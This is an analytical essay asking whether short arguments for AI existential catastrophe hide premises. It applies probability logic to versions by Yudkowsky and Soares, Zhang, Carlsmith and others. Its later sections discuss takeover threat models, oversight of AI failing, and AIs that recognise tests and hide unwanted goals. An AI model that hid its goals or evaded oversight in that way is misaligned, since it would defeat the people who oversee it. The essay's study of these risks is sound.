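# Do short arguments for AI catastrophe have fewer premises, or do they hide them?

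## What do the short and long versions of the argument say?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds human ability at most tasks. Some researchers, philosophers and writers argue that success could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Their main worry is that people might fail to control a system far more capable than themselves, and that it might achieve goals nobody intended at humanity's expense. Writers on the subject call such a system a superintelligence. Alignment is the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

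The shortest version of the argument for AI catastrophe fits on a book cover, while a much-discussed longer version has six numbered premises. People who study these arguments disagree about whether the short versions are stronger or only look stronger.

### Terms

A **premise** is a claim that an argument needs in order to reach its conclusion. The argument "Ana's train gets in at half past seven, so she will be at the party by eight" has one stated premise, about the train. It also has **hidden premises**, which are needed but unstated, such as that the trip from the station takes under half an hour. A hidden premise may be obvious (Ana is on the train) or doubtful (there will be a taxi).

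When several claims must all be true together, each one is a **conjunct**. For example, if Ana arrives by eight only when her train is on time and a taxi is free, the two conjuncts are that the train is on time and that a taxi is free.

**Conditional probability** is the probability that one claim is true if another is. Ana's chance of finding a taxi might be 80% if her train is on time, and much lower if it arrives late, after the other passengers have taken the cabs. **Decomposition** means splitting a claim into steps, giving each a probability, and multiplying them. If the train has a 90% chance of being on time, the chance of both a punctual train and a free taxi is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given". The second number has to be the conditional probability, not Ana's chance of finding a taxi on an average night.

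A **compressed version** of a case states it in few premises or few words, and an **expanded version** writes out the needed steps separately.

Hidden premises are common in arguments about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. The typical conclusion rested on five premises, and 76% of conclusions rested on at least one that the speaker never stated. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing permanent AI safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. He left out the premise that makes this discouraging, which is that nobody has ever kept complex software bug-free indefinitely.

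Guests stated nearly all their factual claims and forecasts aloud, but left about a third of their causal claims and over 40% of their value judgements unspoken. These shares depend on the method, because the models filled gaps on the assumption that each speaker was coherent. A reader less willing to fill gaps would find fewer hidden premises, though two human coders did check the results for thirty speakers. Pessimists about AI gave slightly longer arguments than optimists, averaging 5.85 premises to the optimists' 5.47.

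### The versions, from the shortest up

The shortest version is the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). "It" is an artificial superintelligence. They claim that if any company or group builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that humanity would lose the conflict.

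The title is a conditional claim about what follows if somebody builds a superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anybody will. The book gives reasons to think that superintelligence is achievable, but according to a Lawfare article, it focuses mainly on what would happen next. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can still prevent superintelligence from being built, so a reader could accept the title and still expect humanity to survive.

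The blogger Reardon makes a different kind of one-sentence argument in *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, that anyone who counts nuclear weapons, bioweapons or climate change as existential risks should count advanced AI as one too. Reardon reasons that those dangers came from human intelligence and that AI would supply far more intelligence, faster. Reardon immediately makes an exception for the case where AI turns out to favour defence over attack, and calls the qualified argument a prima facie case for worry.

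Two premises are enough to drop the "if" from the book's title. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), analyse this argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do become extremely powerful, "they will destroy humanity".

The second premise is close to the title of the book, which doesn't assert the first. Cappelen and colleagues then ask how each premise could be false, and find four ways for humanity to survive. The first premise is false if the science proves too hard or if humanity bans the research. The second is false if powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy people, or if people can reliably detect and disable the AIs that do have a reason.

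The philosophers treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. To estimate the chance of survival, they ask how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed. They use "destroy" broadly, to cover extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, if any of these happens within a few thousand years.

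Linchuan Zhang (2026), in *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, goes up to four:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will outperform people at "almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks".
2. Many of these AIs will be "goal-seeking minds acting in the real world", and more than good pattern-matchers.
3. Nobody can specify what these minds will want or check what they will do, as programmers can with traditional software. Developers can only "grow and shape them, and hope the shaping holds".
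4. "This can all end very badly."

The last step of Zhang's essay uses "can", where the book uses an unqualified "dies". A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the essay is titled *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, praised this as an admission of uncertainty. But Zhang replied that he had deliberately removed many of the hedges he would normally include, because he thought the essay would be more pleasant to read without them.

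A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog also uses four steps, in a post called "The Basic Case for Doom":

1. "We're going to build superintelligent AI."
2. It will be "agent-like", with long-term goals that it tries to achieve.
3. "We won't be able to align it", so its goals will differ from the ones people want it to have.
4. An AI that is agent-like and unaligned will kill everyone, or do something about as bad.

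Zhang and Bentham's Bulldog both ask readers to consider whether each step seems implausible. Bentham's Bulldog then decomposes the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the four steps. A reader who gives every step even odds gets 1/16, or about 6%. The blogger's own rough figures are 50% for the first step (within the next decade), 60% for the second, 30% for the third and 70% for the fourth, which also multiply to about 6%. The multiplication is valid only if each figure after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. The 30%, for instance, has to be the chance that alignment fails if people have built a superintelligence with long-term goals.

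Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a six-premise argument whose conclusion is an existential catastrophe by 2070.

These versions differ in their conclusions as well as their length. Zhang's essay concludes that catastrophe is possible, while the book's title presents it as certain. The two-premise argument allows thousands of years, Carlsmith allows about fifty, and the 6% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog covers only a superintelligence built within a decade. Somebody who finds one version more convincing than another may be responding more to its conclusion than to its number of steps.

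### Why write a short version?

Zhang wrote the essay after reviewing earlier introductions to AI risk and finding most of them overcomplicated. Some included extraneous details, others relied on elaborate analogies, and others focused on insider debates, answering objections that newcomers had never heard. Zhang also disliked jargon, a science-fiction tone, and asides about how one writer's argument differs from another's. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly complained that Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical digressions obscure a fairly simple argument.

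Zhang admits he only partly succeeded. When he reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, he told readers it had come out "longer and more detailed" than a simplest case perhaps should be. He had planned 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote about 2,500, not counting footnotes and captions. He included some of the extra detail because he could not see how else to make the piece entertaining. Partly because the essay was already long, he left out the danger, raised by a commenter, that a handful of people might control vastly superhuman AI.

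He also granted that Reardon's case is simpler in an important sense for readers who start with the right background beliefs. But he said he would like someone to rewrite it without the in-group jargon and the "tacit assumptions".

Zhang's essay grew to twice its planned word count and still has four steps. Cappelen and colleagues spend a whole academic paper analysing an argument with two premises. A long text can therefore make an argument with few premises. Zhang's reasons for brevity mostly concern word count, because he wanted newcomers to follow the case and keep reading. Whether a case with fewer steps is more likely to be right is a separate question.

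### Two views about length

In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner (2024) puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2–20%, which is low by the standards of LessWrong, where the post appeared. Zoellner says an argument strong enough to overturn expert opinion would have to meet two conditions. Each of its claims must be self-evident or supported by evidence, and it must be logically simple, which Zoellner takes to mean that a person can state it in a sentence or two. Zoellner requires simplicity because each extra step in an argument is one more thing that could turn out to be false, and one more place to make a mistake. Outside pure mathematics, Zoellner thinks, arguments with several "therefores" rarely hold up.

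Zoellner illustrates the right form with an argument about nuclear power. Most experts hold that nuclear power costs more than solar power. Zoellner disagrees, because regulators require nuclear plants to be as safe as possible, and no rival technology faces a similar rule. A reader can reject this argument, but it is short enough that the two sides can go straight to the evidence, such as whether any country has built nuclear plants more cheaply.

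Zoellner also objects that a long list of separate arguments mostly reflects what its compiler was looking for, since anyone can collect a hundred considerations on one side of a question and an opponent can collect a hundred on the other. This selection problem would exist even if the arguments were all independent of one another.

Zoellner considers the existing short arguments for catastrophe weak and gives them only a little weight. In Zoellner's view, they amount to saying that advanced AI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AI could therefore doom everyone. In the comments, several readers disputed the link between an argument's length and its strength.

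Carlsmith took the opposite view in a 2021 online exchange about the six-premise report. Some readers distrusted the format, and one contrasted it with the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in that reader's view examines a single key argument from every side and had perhaps never rested anything important on six steps with a probability for each. Carlsmith answered that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is easy to read as a multi-step argument, in which superintelligence arrives, it gains a decisive advantage, and doom follows. People argue from many premises all the time, Carlsmith wrote, though "sometimes the premises are suppressed". Putting a number on each premise is unusual.

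Carlsmith warned that leaving a claim undivided "can risk obscuring conjunctiveness", meaning that it can hide how many things must all be true for the claim to hold. Carlsmith accepted that splitting a claim into stages can also mislead, and the report has an appendix that restates the argument in fewer premises as a partial check. But Carlsmith still favored decomposition, because even rough numbers attached to separate premises allow a critic to say which premise is wrong and by how much. Carlsmith expected that most people who rejected the report's overall estimate would turn out to dispute particular premises, not the method.

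## Does an argument with fewer premises have fewer ways to fail?

Zoellner's preference for short arguments starts from a point about probability that nobody in this dispute denies. When several claims must all be true, adding one more cannot make the combination likelier. For three claims the rule, which textbooks call the chain rule, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and it extends in the same way to any number of claims. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so a new one lowers the product unless the new claim is certain given the earlier ones. Ana's chance of a punctual train and a free taxi was 72%. If she also needs a driver who can find the house, and that has a 95% chance given the other two, her chance drops to about 68%. (People often judge the other way and rate a detailed story above one of its own parts, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.)

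The premises of a short argument tend to be broader and more doubtful than those of a longer version, so which argument is more likely to fail depends on how much more doubtful they are, as well as on how many there are. Counting premises would be enough if the short argument were the long one with some premises removed and the rest unchanged, but usually it isn't.

### What uncertain premises guarantee

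The chain rule needs conditional probabilities, but often a reader has only a rough confidence in each premise on its own and wants to know how much confidence in the conclusion follows. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, addresses this with an example. A student, John, reads a notice saying that either Dullard or Bright will give the week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright, who says he is on his way to an appointment, and concludes that Dullard must be lecturing. John's argument is valid, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. But the notice might be wrong, and Bright might be lying.

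His friend Mary objects that a valid argument can have very probable premises and a conclusion that is certainly false. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 won't win" is almost certainly true, and so is the same claim about every other ticket. Together, these claims entail that no ticket will win.

A third student, Jane, shows how far things can go wrong. Call a claim's uncertainty 1 minus its probability. Then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The proof takes three steps:

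1. If one claim entails another, the other is at least as probable. "It's square" cannot be likelier than "it has four sides".
2. Joining all the premises with "and" gives a single premise that entails the conclusion, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the joined premise.
3. The joined premise is false only if at least one of its parts is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the parts' separate chances of being false.

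For the last step, Jane uses a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 must have at least a 70% chance of both being true. If John is 99% sure of each of his two premises, he has to be at least 98% sure of his conclusion. In the lottery, a million uncertainties of one in a million add up to 1, so the rule sets no minimum probability for the conclusion.

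Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with seeing why this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes proved it first, in 1966.

The table applies the rule to premises that a reader finds 80% likely, each judged alone.

| Number of premises | Lowest possible chance that all are true | Chance if they are independent | Highest possible chance |
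|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 6 | 0% | 26% | 80% |

Claims are independent when the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others. The zeros are possible because premises can be false in different futures. Suppose there are five equally likely futures, and each of five premises is false in a different one. Each premise has an 80% chance of being true, but all five are never true together. Adding a sixth premise that is false in any one of these futures keeps the chance that all are true at zero. At the other extreme, if six premises, each 80% likely, are either all true or all false, the chance that all six are true is 80%, the same as for one premise.

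Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if a conclusion depends on every premise and each premise has uncertainty e, then 1/e or more premises guarantee no probability above zero for the conclusion. If each premise is 80% likely, its uncertainty is 0.2, so five premises are enough to remove the guarantee. They treat independence between premises as an extra assumption about the world that logic doesn't supply.

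These are floors, and a floor of zero does not make the conclusion improbable. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study argument forms with three or more premises and find that extra premises widen the range of probabilities the conclusion could have. So a reader who judges six premises separately ends up knowing less about the conclusion than one who judges two. (It might also be true for reasons that none of the premises mention.)

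The range narrows to a single value if each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true, as in Bentham's Bulldog's decomposition. Six conditional figures of 80% give about 26% for the whole chain, whether or not the steps are independent. A reader who sees six numbers beside six premises therefore needs to know whether the numbers are conditional.

### Extra premises that do no harm

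Zoellner's warning about longer arguments also assumes that the conclusion depends on every detail. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 of them are Democrats" follows from the thousand reports, but believing it would be rash, because one wrong report is enough to spoil the inference. "At least 600 are Democrats" is a much safer conclusion from the same thousand premises. It doesn't depend on any single report, and it holds unless at least 30 of the 629 are wrong.

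Adams and Levine proved a sharper version of the rule for such cases, which weights each premise's uncertainty by how essential the premise is. The weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes this one and whose removal would make the argument invalid. Suppose each report in the survey has a 1% chance of error. The weight is 1/30 for each Democrat's report and zero for everyone else's, so the uncertainty of "at least 600" is at most 629 × 0.01 ÷ 30, or about 21%. The conclusion is therefore at least 79% likely, even if the errors are not independent. Without the weights, the uncertainties add up to 10, so the rule gives no guarantee.

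Giving three separate reasons for the same step, when any one would be enough, lengthens the text but makes the step less likely to fail.

### Why counting premises settles nothing

Anyone can turn a long argument into a short one by writing "and" between the premises. Joining Bentham's Bulldog's four steps this way produces a single premise, which still has a probability of about 6%.

A less obvious method is to keep one premise and pack the rest into an "if". The argument then has the form "A; if A then C":

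1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. If they do, it will kill everyone or do something about as bad.

On the blogger's figures, the opening premise has a probability of 50%. The "if" premise has to cover long-term goals (60%), failed alignment (30%) and a lethal outcome (70%), so its probability is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 12.6%, provided that this is the only way a superintelligence leads to catastrophe. Multiplying by 50% gives 6.3%, as before. Somebody who glances at the two-premise version and gives each premise 80% gets 64%, about ten times as much. They may have good reasons for a higher figure than the blogger's, but the smaller number of premises isn't one of them.

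Cappelen and colleagues analyse a two-premise argument of this form and find four ways it can fail, two for each premise. The number of premises is a poor guide to the number of ways an argument can fail, which is what a cautious reader cares about.

One premise can also become several. "People will build a superintelligence" could become three claims: the science works out, the money lasts, and governments allow it. If the original claim has a 50% chance, the three conditional probabilities must multiply to 50%, or about 79% each if they are equal. Splitting adds premises without changing the overall probability. A 26% chance of catastrophe can appear as six steps at 80%, three at 64%, two at 51% or one at 26%. The rule "fewer premises are safer" holds if the premises are equally probable, but merging steps produces less probable premises.

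### When the shorter argument really is safer

There is a condition under which the short version does win. The premises of the longer argument must entail those of the shorter one, but not the reverse, and the shorter list must still lead to the conclusion. By the rule about squares and four-sided shapes, the shorter list is then at least as probable. Edgington's proof of that rule also shows how much there is to gain. If the long list L entails the short list S, then

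P(S) = P(L) + P(S and not L).

Removing premises from an argument raises the probability that all its premises are true by the probability that the remaining premises are true and at least one removed premise is false. If that probability is zero, the shorter list is no more likely to be true than the longer one.

The clearest example is the intelligence explosion, or "FOOM", an idea long associated with Yudkowsky. An AI good enough at AI research might improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and go from below human level to far above it in a short time. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Asterisk, Collier complains that the book's case depends on a sudden jump, but the book hardly defends the idea, giving it two sentences in the introduction. The book holds that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence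 and so cannot learn from its mistakes. Collier thinks people who expect gradual progress can reasonably hope to learn from weaker systems along the way.

Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) that the explosion is "not load bearing" for the core argument. The book's story of an AI takeover deliberately features a system that cannot improve itself much until well after it has disempowered humanity. Harms also denies that having only one attempt depends on speed. He compares it to deflecting an asteroid, where earlier experience with spacecraft helps, but people still have only one chance because a failure would kill everyone.

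Suppose, using invented figures, that the book's other premises are true, that a sudden jump then has a 40% chance, and that catastrophe follows 90% of the time with a jump and 50% of the time without one. The chance of a jump followed by catastrophe is 36%, and the chance of catastrophe without a jump is 30%. An argument that requires the jump covers only the first case, while an argument that drops this claim covers both, for a total of 66%. If catastrophe followed only 5% of the time without a jump, the total would be 39%, so dropping the claim would add only 3 percentage points.

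Removing the jump from the list of premises can't hurt the argument, but how much it helps depends on the chance of catastrophe without a jump, which Harms and Collier disagree about. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that describing the missing premise as a full intelligence explosion was too extreme. She still thinks the book needs some radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. Without one, she finds its case "maybe plausible" but cannot see how it could be certain. Likewise, in the invented figures, catastrophe is 90% likely if the jump happens and 66% likely if we don't assume whether it happens. The shorter argument is more likely to apply, but its premises give weaker support to its conclusion.

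Collier also noticed a premise in Harms's definition of the "It" in the book's title, a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world". That definition makes "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" nearly a truism. Collier replied that not every misaligned superintelligence would obviously have that capability, since taking over the world involves problems that raw intelligence may not solve. Some of the biology in the usual scenarios, for instance, might need long rounds of real experiments. Under Harms's definition, this becomes a doubt about whether anyone will build such a thing, instead of about whether everyone would die if they did.

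The test also shows when an argument has replaced a premise rather than removed it. AnthonyC, a commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, offered Zoellner a case with "no need for anything like RSI/FOOM" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The case relies instead on a claim about hardware, that an AI that reasoned as well as a person would from the start run far faster than a brain, have far more working memory, and be able to follow many trains of thought at once. That may well be a better premise than an intelligence explosion, but somebody could accept the explosion and reject the hardware claim. Neither version entails the other, so the reader has to compare their probabilities directly.

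A writer can also weaken a premise without removing it. Bentham's Bulldog gives even odds to a superintelligence within the next decade. Without the date, the claim must be at least as probable, but the conclusion also changes because it no longer has a deadline.

Some weaker premises take more words to state. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out the argument it criticises, including the premise that the future will very likely be bad if most goal-directed superhuman AIs have bad goals. That premise has support if at least one of several claims is true. One is that such AIs would rapidly destroy humanity, which could happen through an intelligence explosion or through extreme skill at designing technology and scheming. Adding an alternative with "or" makes the text longer but never makes the premise less probable, whereas adding a condition with "and" never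 makes it more probable. If two claims each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is between 30% and 60%, and it is 51% if they are independent.

A weaker conclusion is easier to support because each "will" in the premises can become a "might well". One reviewer on LessWrong, in *Book Review*, would put "probably" before "dies" in the book's title and otherwise agrees with it. Collier went further and wrote that she would agree with a book claiming "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone has to reject the original title, but could be almost certain that the risk is serious.

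However, a weaker conclusion supports less drastic policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt and international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful chips available in 2024. Collier argues that such proposals depend on their specific beliefs about how AI will develop, and that people with a less extreme view should support different policies. Others don't think doom has to be nearly certain to be a priority. When Zoellner put the chance of doom at 2–20%, one commenter replied that this would still make it the most important thing in the world.

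### The replies to Zoellner

RobertM, a LessWrong commenter, called Zoellner's demand for an argument of one or two sentences "obviously wrong" for two reasons. First, how long an argument has to be depends largely on what the speaker and listener already agree on. RobertM could give a colleague a new argument about AI in a few lines, but would need many more for a newcomer, who would first need the basic concepts explained and defended. Second, many sentences in an argument clarify which argument the speaker is giving and are not conjuncts. For example, suppose Ana's host expects her by eight because she is on the 6:40 train, which gets in at 7:30. If the train actually left at 6:42, the host still has good reason to expect her by eight.

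RobertM then gave a short argument for readers who already expect superintelligence within a few decades. It holds that superintelligence will not have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give AI any particular set of values using current methods, and most of the people at the frontier don't regard this as a real problem. RobertM called this self-evident while admitting that many people disagree. Zoellner answered that a claim many people dispute can't be self-evident.

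Another commenter, TAG, thought both of them were partly wrong. TAG distinguished the argument a speaker states from its "Platonic" form, which includes every premise the conclusion needs and nothing else. People who know each other's assumptions can state an argument very briefly, but leaving premises unsaid doesn't make the argument more probable. Its probability depends on how many premises the Platonic form has and how likely each one is. TAG told RobertM that, by this standard, the short argument had skipped almost everything. It took for granted that "human values" is a coherent idea and that AIs will be agents driven by values.

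RobertM replied that no interesting claim has a complete argument two sentences long, so Zoellner's standard would rule out every such claim. Zoellner's own model argument is incomplete. Safety rules can explain why nuclear power costs more than solar only if they account for enough of its cost. Zoellner expects a critic to ask what fraction they account for, but the argument as stated omits that premise.

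TAG nevertheless concluded that Zoellner was "right for not quite the right reasons". If the complete argument for catastrophe is a long chain, every step has to be very likely. A six-step chain reaches 50% only if the steps average about 89%, and 90% only if they average about 98%. Anyone who claims near-certainty for a conclusion that depends on six things has to be nearly certain of all six, including any the summary leaves out.

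Zoellner's worry about mistakes is also justified. An inference can be faulty even when its premises are true, so each inference is in effect another uncertain premise of the form "if these, then that". A ten-step proof gives its author ten chances to make a mistake. If the author still relies on the same ten steps, shortening the write-up leaves all ten chances in place and gives critics fewer written steps to check.

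## Which steps do the short versions leave out?

TAG proposed counting the premises a conclusion needs. To do that, a reader must first find the unstated ones. A simple test identifies them, and applying it to the short arguments for AI catastrophe reveals several premises that informed people dispute.

### How to find a hidden premise

A reader can find an argument's missing premises by looking for situations in which every stated premise is true but the conclusion is false. The claim that would rule out such a situation is a missing premise. For example, an argument might conclude that Ana will arrive at half past seven because her train gets in then. She could fall asleep and stay on the train, so the argument also needs the premise that she gets off at the right station. The reader can repeat this until the only situations left are too far-fetched to matter.

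Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Hitchcock (1985) noted in *Enthymematic Arguments* that, outside mathematics and careful philosophy, most arguments could have true premises and a false conclusion.

You can always fill the gap between an argument's premises and its conclusion by adding the claim that if all the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. For Ana, the added claim is "if Ana's train gets in at half past seven, she will be at the party by eight". The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, calls this the associated conditional and warns that it doesn't help in criticising an argument. It can be added to any argument, even a bad one, because it only repeats the original inference. Anyone who can judge whether it is true could have judged the argument without it.

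The argument "Max is a bat, so Max can fly" leaves out a premise, but adding "if Max is a bat, Max can fly" explains nothing. In *Enthymematic Arguments*, Hitchcock generalises that "if" sentence over a term it repeats. Replacing "Max" with "anything" gives "anything that is a bat can fly", which a reader can check against other bats.

Govier cautions that a generalisation may commit people to more than they meant. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, uses the bat example to show why it helps to consider both claims. If Max's wings are torn, someone can still believe that bats can fly while denying that Max can. Similarly, a reader might accept that cleverer agents usually beat less clever ones but doubt that this holds for machines that people build, test and can switch off.

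The search for missing premises also has to stop somewhere. Every argument assumes that its words mean something, but Govier doesn't count such assumptions as missing premises, because they don't fill a gap between the premises and the conclusion. She recalls a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise won't draw an obvious conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that permits it, then a rule for using that rule, and so on forever. When Govier tried to make two short, sensible arguments airtight, she needed so many additions that she called the result "a critical and pedagogic monster".

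Finding a hidden premise is therefore not an objection by itself, since the premise may be nearly certain. Ten hidden premises that each have a 99.9% chance of being true, given the ones before, lower the probability of the whole chain by only about 1%, while a single premise with a 30% chance lowers it by 70%.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse the two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so the test reveals no missing premise. But the "if" premise is the associated conditional of the cruder argument "AI systems will become extremely powerful, so they will destroy humanity", and adding an argument's associated conditional as a premise always makes it valid. The disputed claims are among the reasons for believing the "if" premise,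 so to find them a reader has to ask how each premise could be false.

Cappelen and colleagues do this with four "survival stories". The argument needs all four of them to be false.

In one story, which the philosophers call a technical plateau, the science proves too hard. They doubt that this will save humanity. More computing power has improved AI fairly predictably, and AI that matches human researchers could speed up its own improvement. Their argument doesn't need superintelligence, because millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. A shortage of training data might delay such systems for decades, but the philosophers are looking thousands of years ahead.

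Humanity could also ban AI research, which "AI Survival Stories" calls a cultural plateau. Governments and companies would have to agree that the danger was real, give up large rewards, stop racing one another, and keep this up for millennia. An accident is one of the more plausible ways to get a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster put an end to airships. But the most likely accidents are small and may not frighten people into a ban. The paper also notes that we don't yet know whether the lessons people drew from past disasters will last a thousand years.

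If extremely powerful AIs arrive, their goals might give them no reason to destroy people. This alignment story doesn't require AIs to be kind, since they could care only about obscure mathematics and be indifferent to people. But companies want AI workers that will help them beat other companies, which already sets AIs against some people. Almost any goal also takes resources that people need, and an AI might resist human control even if its goals were harmless in themselves. Cappelen and colleagues add that indifference wouldn't last, because if a company's AIs flew off into space and left humanity alone, the company would go back to work on AIs it could use.

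The remaining story is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that intends to destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks add up over time. A constant 0.1% chance of disaster each year, for example, gives a cumulative chance of about 63% over a thousand years. AI could help people make AI safer, but dangerous abilities might sometimes develop faster than the defences. And if oversight did work, developers would be tempted to build something more powerful.

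Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the risk is a product of four conditional probabilities:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

Cappelen and colleagues calculate this for several imaginary readers. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a story comes true if the stories to its left do not.

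| Reader | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's 21.6%, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each story fails, and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Someone who gives each story between 5% and 25% ends up with a risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is about 32%.)

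Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because they think the obstacles to each story make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. To keep the risk under 5%, a reader who is 80% sure that a plateau will save humanity also has to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will succeed if both plateaus fail.

The percentages in the table are only illustrations, and they assume the list of stories is complete. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve every figure in the last column. Cappelen and colleagues allow for extra stories but see no reason to think these would vindicate the strong optimist.

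### What Zhang's last step needs

In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, Zhang (writing on Substack as Linch, 2026) moves from the claim that nobody can specify advanced AIs' goals to the claim that "This can all end very badly". Even if companies build goal-seeking AIs that are better than people at nearly everything, and nobody can specify or check their goals, things could still turn out well if training happened to produce acceptable goals. Zhang grants that there is some chance of this.

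Because his conclusion is only that things "can" end badly, the missing claims only have to be possible together. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, a reader needs them to be likely together. They are roughly these:

1. The AIs would pursue their goals single-mindedly enough to come into serious conflict with people.
2. Their goals would differ from human goals by enough to matter.
3. They would accept the death or disempowerment of humanity as the price of getting what they want.
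4. They would not drop those goals after thinking them over.
5. They would win.
6. Nobody would find and fix the problem first.

The body of the essay gives reasons for several of these. For example, AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them and can hide signs of unwanted goals. AIs might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, or people might die as a side effect, perhaps because data centres would run more efficiently without an atmosphere. Nobody will dispute the hidden premise in that last example, that people need air, but the six claims in the list are more doubtful.

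### Goals pursued at any cost

Zhang's second step is that many AIs will be "goal-seeking minds", which covers a wide range of behaviour. Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' 2022 list of counterarguments, starts at one extreme with a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores highest on a single consistent scale. It has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, so it can come into conflict with almost anyone. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

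No physical system can fully maximise utility, because the calculations are too hard. Real agents lie on a spectrum, with the thermostat at the low end. Grace imagines AIs that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast like a capable manager, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they weren't built to behave that way. She doubts the market would favour extreme maximisers. If these tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have reason to prefer tamer systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

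Defenders answer that companies and armies badly want AIs that pursue goals. Zhang argues, for example, that an AI that advises a factory owner is less useful than one that runs the whole factory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things. A chess program that reliably wins will protect its queen and set traps, and they call this "wanting" to win.

These replies make it likely that companies will build AIs that plan and act on their own, and Zhang points out that some AIs already do this, including ones that carry out coding projects. But Grace's Walmart AIs plan and act too. The replies don't settle how far along the spectrum such AIs would be, or how far along an AI must be to be dangerous. Grace thinks humans are already enough like maximisers to be alarming, so she doesn't claim that the danger starts only at the extreme.

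Grace also notes that the danger requires long-term goals. Somebody who cares only about winning the timed chess game they are playing has no reason to spend time gathering resources. Bentham's Bulldog includes long-term goals in the second step of "The Basic Case for Doom", but Zhang's four steps don't mention them.

### Goals that are slightly wrong

Zhang describes the AIs' goals as "different enough from what we want" and, a few paragraphs later, as only "slightly different". In the first description, Zhang assumes that the difference is large enough to be dangerous, while the second implies that even a small difference would be.

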